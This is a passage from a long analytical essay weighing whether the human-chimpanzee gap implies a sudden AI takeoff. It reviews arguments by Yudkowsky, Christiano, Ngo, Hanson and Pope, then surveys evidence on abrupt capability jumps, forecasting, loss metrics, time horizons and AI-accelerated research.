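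A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking is worth little, natural selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, made extra brain tissue more useful, until a larger brain was worth the energy it used. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it.

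The growth of the brain suggests that its benefits rose relative to its drawbacks, but better algorithms are only one possible reason. Cooking could have made energy easier to get. A richer culture could have given a large brain more to learn, even if the way it learned stayed the same. In González-Forero's model, brains grew as a by-product of selection on the ovaries. So the energy argument gives the fourth premise some support but does not establish it.

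Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence did not become harder to improve as it increased, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He considers the objection that competition among hominins increasingly favoured better brains, so selection for intelligence was stronger in the later period. In that case, each unit of selection might have achieved less and less.

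His answer uses two approximations from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s* in a population of *N*, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. If the advantage fell to 0.03%, the chance would be 0.06% and the spread would take more than 2 million years. Brain evolution would have almost stopped if improvements had come to give so small an advantage.

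This is a good argument against steeply falling returns measured in offspring, but a weaker one against steeply falling returns measured in intelligence, because a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one. Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that hominins competed for the cleverest mates. If they did, someone only slightly cleverer than a rival could have had many more children, but competition for mates doesn't amplify a small gain in intelligence for an AI system working on a scientific problem.

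He also argues that if returns were falling, other species would have almost caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous, for instance, and none has taken over the world by being far more poisonous than the rest. But other hominins, such as Neanderthals, did come close, and we have no near competitors today because they died out.

### Adding self-improvement

Yudkowsky's expectation of a very fast takeoff also depends on self-improvement. Natural selection improved hominin brains, and hominins couldn't use their intelligence to speed this up by redesigning their neurons. An AI system that is good at computer science could improve its own design, then use the improved design to find the next improvement.

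Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. The reactor's multiplier was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late, after other atoms had decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same multiplier on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The speed of a self-reproducing process therefore depends on both the multiplier and the length of each round. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system could make its rounds very short by rewriting software or renting more computers, rather than waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

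He describes three possible outcomes. If the multiplier is below 1, self-improvement gradually stops because each gain is harder to find than the last. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy but remains part of it. If it is well above 1 and the rounds are short, a single system could get far ahead of everyone else. We can't infer which outcome to expect from the history of hominins, because they didn't go through this kind of self-improvement. At most, we can get some idea from it of how hard it is to improve a mind.

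Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution to sudden AI progress. Suppose engineers needed 80 years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to go from there to us. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so he thinks of human intelligence as a small addition to something that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

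Yudkowsky accepts that engineers might find the icing harder than evolution did, but he sees no particular reason to expect it. The larger difficulty is that AI hasn't gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. A program that writes essays but can't look after itself in a forest can't be ranked above or below *Homo erectus*. Without an AI system that clearly corresponds to the cake, it's hard to say how much icing remains.

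### From better algorithms to bigger brains

In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic". He argued that humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make one, because organ size can change quickly. He also thought it pointless to predict the arrival of advanced AI from the growth of computing power alone.

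On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares put more emphasis on size. They call the human brain a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware, and say that the main visible difference is that it is three or four times as big. They don't deny that its wiring changed. But a reader of the website might expect a threshold to come from a larger model, rather than from a better design, as a reader of the 2013 paper would.

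The evidence on brains makes the later emphasis more plausible than the earlier one. Human brains have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of their size. Du and colleagues also estimate that growth alone would have taken about two million years, not much less than evolution actually took, so the argument that it would have been quicker is weak. Still, a small change in wiring could have mattered a great deal without changing the number of neurons.

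If size were what mattered, AI should already have had many chances to cross the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, was 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase, or more than six triplings. The models became much more useful, but no tripling had an effect like the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The next tripling still could, since a threshold may lie anywhere, but tripling a model's size is not enough by itself.

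Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know what the human threshold was. It could have been communication, the abstract concepts that made communication valuable, a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough, or something nobody has thought of. They conclude that we can't tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. They also accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems learned from human writing from the start.

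The admission is reasonable, but it weakens the fifth premise. If we don't know what caused the human gain, we can't check whether AI development shares the cause. The argument is also little help in predicting timing, because a threshold in an unknown quantity could be one year away or thirty. Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument mainly as a reason to act early. They say that their central claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on whether takeoff is fast or slow.

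The comparison between human and chimpanzee brains can also support a fast takeoff without a jump in the underlying progress. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, and a 60% chance that it will last less than five, even if progress is continuous. One reason is that humans have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees might be unable to do even 20% of human tasks no matter how evolution had shaped them. So an AI that could do 20% of the tasks might need only a modest increase in size to do all of them.

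### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply to the argument from evolution. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, even though the economy now takes around 25 years to double. His main reason for this prediction is that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which should have almost as much impact.

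Christiano considers chimpanzees the best argument against his view. If the slightly worse AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the world would have little warning before the better one arrived. But he thinks the comparison is weak, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

Natural selection can't favour a trait because it will someday allow an animal's descendants to do science. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge on to the next generation. A simple change that would have made apes much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once the environment began to reward culture, selection improved the ability quickly. Alexander compares this to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. When the company opens one, its sales go from almost nothing to millions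 overnight, although its products haven't changed.

AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. If a simple change would make an AI ten times better, Christiano expects them to make it as soon as they can, probably while the system is still weak. Usefulness should then rise fairly steadily.

AI Impacts agrees, and adds that if evolution had selected for human-like success from the beginning, it should have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and human-like but somewhat worse abilities. The small-brained toolmaker *Homo floresiensis* may be close to such an animal. AI Impacts gives a similar answer to people who expect more computing power to cause a jump. If extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it. The group would take the argument from evolution more seriously if researchers showed that individual humans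 are radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting for, and that this explains our success better than sharing innovations does.

Christiano's reply also limits how much we can learn from the human case, even if we aren't sure he's right. Let *p* be the probability that, if progress in intelligence is naturally smooth, a shift in selection pressure would still make it look sudden. The chance of seeing a jump like ours is then at least *p* if progress is smooth and at most 1 if it isn't, so seeing one can raise the odds that progress isn't smooth by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one third, the odds at most triple. That could matter to someone who started with even odds, but someone who started at 1 to 20 would still think a jump unlikely.

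### Yudkowsky's answer

In 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay almost line by line in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, a transcript that also includes a conversation between the two. Yudkowsky agreed that the path to general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. But he thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance, by reasoning that the jump might not recur because evolution and AI development are different, and that we can therefore go back to expecting smooth progress.

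Yudkowsky argues that the human case shows what kinds of mind are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. The brains that solved hominins' problems, such as making handaxes and outwitting one another, could also design nuclear plants. He concludes that a fairly small addition to an ape must be able to open up a huge range of new tasks at once. This holds whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers might find a similar addition.

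Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that a slightly worse system should have almost as much impact. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but much less than 10% of our effect on the world, and that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled even a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. These examples show that a slightly worse design can have a much smaller effect, but not how often this happens, and he picked cases that support his argument.

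*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* supports the argument for sudden progress with an idea from optimisation, the search for settings that give the best result. It pictures a landscape in which each point is a possible brain design and the height is that design's intelligence. Evolution can take only small steps, so if intelligence rose suddenly, the landscape must have cliffs. A search that aims directly at greater height may be more likely to run into them. A commenter replies in Christiano's defence that evolution might have wandered across level ground until selection began to favour intelligence, then climbed an ordinary slope. Several million years later, we couldn't easily tell a cliff from a slope that evolution had only just begun to climb.

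The two men also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that self-improvement multipliers of 0.999 and 1.001 produce completely different outcomes, although the two systems are almost identical. He is right about the eventual outcomes, but a multiplier just above 1 takes many rounds to have much effect, so whether anyone would have time to react depends on how long each round takes.

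Their forecasts are closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. Christiano imagines AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them would be over within a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). No real process could speed up without limit, but this is hardly gradual by ordinary standards. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, even by his own definition.

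### Whether developers will miss something simple

Christiano's reply assumes that people won't neglect a simple and powerful improvement for as long as evolution did. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He breaks the reply into two claims. He gives a 50% chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all the simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems. Ngo calls these numbers very rough and doesn't combine them, but if the two claims were independent, the chance that both were true would be 15%.

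He considers three possible explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gives each a probability of being the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Its value could rise abruptly once those skills improve |
| Evolution didn't directly select for cultural skills | 45% | The human jump tells us little, as Christiano argues |
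| Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | Some skills could improve quickly once others are in place |

The first explanation fits the models in which a small gain in copying accuracy makes traditions last much longer. Ngo gives the first and third explanations a combined probability of 55%, so he thinks it slightly more likely than not that the main explanation favours a fast takeoff.

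Developers could miss a simple improvement because nobody thinks of it, or because most experts dismiss it. Ngo's example is neural networks, which AI researchers neglected after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

AI may be more prone to such oversights than other technologies. Engineers design most of a bridge, but a training process sets a neural network's parameters, and nobody fully understands the result. Developers might also reward whatever is easy to measure instead of what they want, and hope that broader abilities follow, which is roughly how evolution produced scientists. And a neglected idea could have a larger effect the later someone finds it, because more computing power would be available to exploit it.

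A commenter on Ngo's post objects that the important difference between evolution and developers is what they select for, rather than how good they are at finding improvements. Evolution selected only weakly for culture even when it was within reach, whereas developers want anything that makes AI more useful. This is a good defence of Christiano's explanation of the past, but it gives less reason to expect smooth progress in future, because developers who want a useful system can still fail to see how to build it. Ngo himself mentions a better reason to expect smooth progress, which is that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. An animal that lacks one essential skill may die, but an AI that lacks one can still be valuable to someone who does that part of the job.

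### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson sees the rise of humans as one of several times when growth sped up. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to estimates of world economic output over the last two million years. Each period of growth has its own doubling time:

| What was growing | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
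| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | About 550 million years ago |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | About 2 million years ago |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode is about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next economy would double every one to three weeks. Another version of the paper gives the figure in days, while Hanson's later post *Testing My Growth Model* suggests doubling every month or faster, after a transition of less than five years.

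On this reading, the human case isn't evidence that brains have a special property. Farming and industry sped up growth by similar factors without any change in the brain, and no single inventor took over the world in either case. AI might likewise bring very fast growth that many people and companies share.

But the pattern depends on very little data. Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and he acknowledges that the size of animal brains doesn't translate directly into economic output. The model's account of industry also looks wrong. It combines an old farming economy with a new industrial one and predicts that the two would contribute equally in 2020. By its formula, the whole economy should then have been growing at the average of the two rates and doubling about every 12 or 13 years. The actual doubling time was about twice as long.

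Yudkowsky objects that Hanson's forecast is far too precise given what we know, and that other people find other precedents just as obvious. He also argues that human economies stay close together because knowledge crosses borders. Hominins pulled away from chimpanzees because hominin genes did not spread to them. Whether one AI project could leave the rest behind would then depend on how easily its improvements spread to others, which we can't infer from growth rates or brain sizes. Alexander calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a new comparison.

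### Culture as a one-time gain

The AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a more specific reason why the human jump won't recur. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he argues that the jump happened because humans stopped losing so much of what each generation learned. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all they learn disappears when they die. Only their genes carry over, and those change very slowly.

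Pope roughly calculates that a brain adjusting itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast through culture as through genes. So once people could pass on a little of what they knew, progress would have sped up enormously, even if their brains had improved only slightly.

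AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on training a few large models, not on creating billions of small ones and deleting what they learned. Developers do often train new models from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model tends to use several times as much computing power as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Even if each uses twice as much, the earlier ones used no more in total than the newest. Reusing everything the earlier models learned would help, but by far less than 100,000-fold.

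Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013. He accepted that accumulating knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, but suggested that humans may be barely across it. We pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while AI systems might copy a skill completely. But the first 1% of the way to complete copying could bring most of the benefit, in which case the rest would add much less than speech did. Yudkowsky doubts this because the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing. However, printing sped up progress over centuries, so it hardly shows that a further improvement would have sudden effects.

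Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems may lack long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and that fixing this could make their abilities suddenly "click". This is closer to the waste Pope describes, since a system that forgets what it learned from each task is in much the same position as Pope's animals. How much this matters depends on how much useful learning is being lost. That may be a great deal, but it is unlikely to be thousands of times all the learning in training.

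Pope is probably right that culture multiplied the effect of a modest change in the brain, but his explanation also leaves out part of the biology. Apes raised in human homes still learn far less than children do, so some inherited difference had to come first, and that difference may itself have been a threshold.

He thinks takeoff could still be fast, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own data in a field such as biology much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study in advance, because developers can experiment with weaker versions first. He argues that we should judge these processes from evidence about AI rather than from human evolution.

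### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however improbable that was. If it arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who asked how hard it is to produce would live on that planet. This undermines a simpler argument that people sometimes make from evolution, which is that human intelligence can't be very hard to produce because a blind process produced it, so engineers should manage it too.

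Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. Yudkowsky illustrates one of their results with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks in a row. Each lock normally takes longer than five hours; some take ten hours and others a hundred. Almost everyone fails, but the few who succeed spend about the same time on each lock, on average, whatever its difficulty.

A hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in a period much shorter than it usually takes to open. If one lock has a small chance *a* of opening in any given minute and the next has a small chance *b*, the chance that the first opens at one particular minute and the second at a later one is about *a* × *b*, whichever minutes we choose. Making a lock harder reduces the chance of every successful sequence by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the openings are spaced when all the locks open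 in time. If *n* hard locks all open within a period *T*, the average gap is *T*/(*n* + 1), or 50 minutes for five locks in five hours.

If evolution on Earth had to pass five hard steps in a habitable period of 5 billion years, the average gap between them would be more than 800 million years, and the chance that a particular step took less than 6 million years would be only about 0.6%. Yudkowsky concludes that the path from ape to human was probably not a hard step, and that any extreme improbability must lie further back, for example in the origin of complex cells. This supports the argument for sudden AI progress, because it suggests that the last stage was as easy as it looks. But the time a hard step takes should be counted from when its prerequisites were in place. If some earlier animals already had them, this step could have taken much longer than 6 million years.

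Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned the whole model in 2025, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that the timing of the major steps may have depended on changes in the environment rather than on luck. Animals, for instance, needed more oxygen than the atmosphere held for most of the Earth's history. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. Or the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from following. If they're right, intelligence could be fairly likely to evolve on a planet like ours, and its late arrival is weak evidence of how difficult it was to evolve.

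Neither account settles how fast AI will improve. Something very unlikely for evolution may be easy for engineers, who can plan a design as a whole. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which hardly ever evolved because half a wheel is useless to an animal. Engineers also know that human intelligence is possible and can study how it works. Observer selection mainly weakens the claim that evolution's success shows intelligence is easy to create.

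### Which premises carry the conclusion

The first three premises have reasonable support, although most of the gain in human power came long after the change in the brain. They make it plausible that a modest change to a mind can eventually have a vast effect, but because they don't establish what made the difference in humans, they don't make a sudden effect likely in AI.

That depends on the fourth and fifth premises, which must both be true of the same cause. If the gain came from better individual minds, the fifth premise requires that AI developers could also find a small change that enables many abilities at once. Christiano gives a good reason to expect them to find such changes earlier than evolution did, and in weaker systems, but Ngo gives a good reason not to rely on this. If the gain came mostly from culture, the fourth premise is false, and the argument needs a new premise about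 AI systems that begin to keep and share what they learn. Pope's calculation suggests that this would have a smaller effect on AI than culture had on humans.

The argument therefore depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Evolution can't supply that evidence, because we can't learn from it how developers choose what to build or how much their systems forget. The prospect of AI improving AI may be the best reason to expect a fast takeoff, but it doesn't support the premise either, because it doesn't depend on any comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

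## Measured jumps and thresholds in AI systems

Researchers can look for thresholds in AI systems much more directly than in hominins. They can train the same model many times, stop at any stage to test it, and look inside it. These experiments can show whether machine abilities appear abruptly and whether anyone can predict them, but they won't show what made humans successful.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

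A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, and called them emergent abilities. They typically showed a model a few solved examples of a task and then asked it to solve a new one. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities.

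*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes Wei's definition, under which such abilities also "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from smaller models. But an abrupt change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. With a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to each correct word, performance improved steadily with model size.

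Suppose a task has 50 steps, errors on different steps are independent, and one error ruins the result:

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | About 60% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% |

From the first row to the fourth, the average number of correct steps rises by 10%, while the success rate rises more than a hundredfold. In the models of culture, the same arithmetic made long skills much harder to copy than short ones.

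Schaeffer's argument counts against a sudden cause, but the effect is still sudden, because a program with five fatal errors is of little use to someone who needs a working one. We could predict when a model will be able to do the whole task if we knew its accuracy on each step and the number of steps, but in practice we often know neither. A model may also learn to correct itself. If a model with an accuracy of 0.90 per step began to catch and fix half its errors, its accuracy would rise to 0.95 and its success rate on a 50-step task would rise 15-fold.

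Some jumps also appear on smooth measures, which give credit for partial improvement, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. One example is induction, a language model's ability to recognise a sequence it has already seen and copy what came next. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this in Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved at different stages of training. After about 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), having seen a random sequence before barely helped the models predict it. By about 2.1 billion tokens, it made the probability they gave to the right next token roughly 16,000 times as high. But the amount of training had roughly doubled between those two points, so the jump was abrupt only relative to the gap between saved copies.

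### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Howe tried to predict induction before it appeared. Induction depends on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which looks back at the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small models with the same settings but different random starting points, and recorded when each formed this component and when it gained induction.

Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler component formed a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training run. Models that formed it early also gained induction early, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). A rule based on how well the model predicted its training text ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

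Howe then used half the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within that window in all of the other 15 runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was right for all 10 models with a wider network and for 9 of the 10 trained on a different artificial language.

To test the rule for false alarms, Howe trained models that couldn't develop induction, for example because their training text contained no repetition. The rule gave no false alarms on the first of these models. But in a language where looking back one token was useful for another purpose, the component formed anyway, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction was blocked. This is the same mistake as inferring from an ape's ability to combine two calls that language is on its way. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave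 no false alarms in 20 blocked runs. With so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 14%.

The 975-step gap also varied. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the gap more than doubled. The ratio between the two step counts was steadier. Across 80 runs, the early sign typically came about 84% of the way to induction, so an early sign at step 5,000 would imply induction at about step 5,950. Predictions based on this ratio were right in all five runs of a further test.

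In related experiments, Howe studied networks that memorise their examples and only much later learn the general rule. The best-controlled forecasting method gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but the warning largely disappeared when Howe changed how the networks learned. This is a serious limitation because AI companies keep changing their training methods.

These results are good evidence that an ability can be predictable even if it appears abruptly. But Howe knew which ability to expect and which component came before it, and could train dozens of two-layer models to check. A company can't train its largest model 30 times, and nobody has identified a similar component for an ability like designing a good experiment.

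### Loss as a guide to ability

For their largest models, companies use a much broader predictor called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

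Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He adds that he doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Such a forecast is hard to refute, since almost any impressive new ability near that level would seem to confirm it.

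Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised this problem in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind the argument. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests:

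| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost identical losses, but their scores differed by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them and still scored below o1 and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed one of the largest recent improvements. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

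Computing power isn't a reliable guide either. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms had improved the models more than larger computers had. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by almost a factor of ten.

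### Whether progress has sped up

To detect a break in a trend, researchers need a scale that works for both weak and strong models. A single test doesn't provide one, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero. Their solution was to combine many tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI built a mathematics index in a similar way, using this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

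1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model three points below a question's difficulty answers correctly 5% of the time, a model at the same level 50%, and a model three points above it 95%. If ability rose steadily, scores on a single hard test would barely change at first, then rise rapidly, then level off. A scale that combines tests avoids this false impression of a jump, but it can also hide a real one. If one ability improves suddenly and only a few of the tests need it, the overall score hardly changes.

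The nonprofit METR uses task length instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed this length doubling every four months, which would be eightfold in a year. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' work "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

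The growth rate of AI systems' time horizons is more certain than the length of those horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but at one doubling every four months, each would count as about 13 months of progress. A model that crossed the easy stretch could look like a discontinuity, a jump well above the past trend, even if it was not unusual.

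Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line, a line with a bend and a curve that shoots up to infinity. They compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of data, then added another data point and repeated this. The test is demanding because a curve that merely bends to fit past data usually predicts new data badly.

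Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why recent training has helped less. There was also little early data for comparison.

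It's less clear that reasoning models caused the speedup. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on its own index in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's measure in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the April speedup. Either the April date is imprecise or something else, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning, had already begun to speed up progress.

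A second break may have occurred in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's test, because two lines always fit past data at least as well as one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it measured the loss on only a small amount of unseen text.

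### Smooth scales and sudden proofs

The practical results have been much more abrupt than the indices. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month. A problem is either open or solved, so even slow progress on it ends in a sudden change.

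Suppose a proof requires 20 insights and an AI system has the same independent chance of finding each one. If it can make 1,000 separate attempts, its chances are:

| Chance of finding each insight | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 3.6% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 55% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | More than 99.9% |

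A fairly modest improvement makes a nearly hopeless problem almost certain to be solved. The last column applies only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. That is much easier in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof, than in research planning, where people might have to carry out 1,000 plans to choose the best one. This difference could partly explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than in work that requires judgment.

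The example shows that smooth progress and sudden proofs are compatible, but not that progress was smooth. It also shows why we couldn't have used an index to predict which problem would be solved next. Nobody knows how many insights a problem needs until someone solves it. Mathematicians have so many open problems that even steady progress would produce frequent surprises.

### Memory and work that builds up

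Yudkowsky and Soares think lasting memory could bring a sudden gain in ability. The usual tests would be poor at detecting this gain, because a model typically starts each task with no memory of the last. A better test would give a system hundreds of related tasks, let it keep what it learned, and measure whether it continued to improve.

Memory alone would not create a threshold in the strict sense. If a system learns the same amount from each task and retains a fraction *k* of its knowledge from one task to the next, its knowledge can never exceed 1/(1 − *k*) times the amount it learns from one task. The same formula gives the average life of a tradition with one learner at a time, and there is no threshold in that case either. Growth would become self-sustaining only if what the system had learned also helped it learn more from the next task.

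AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can already build on work by others. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. New entries can build on earlier ones, and by April 2026 four recent contributions had been credited to AI agents. However, some of the ideas may have been in the agents' training data, and the agents were adding to work that people had started. A stronger sign of cumulative culture would be a group of agents that kept improving the record for a long time without new ideas from people.

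### AI research that speeds up AI research

Researchers have tried harder to measure feedback in AI research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, than any other possible machine threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the investigators found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The investigators thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

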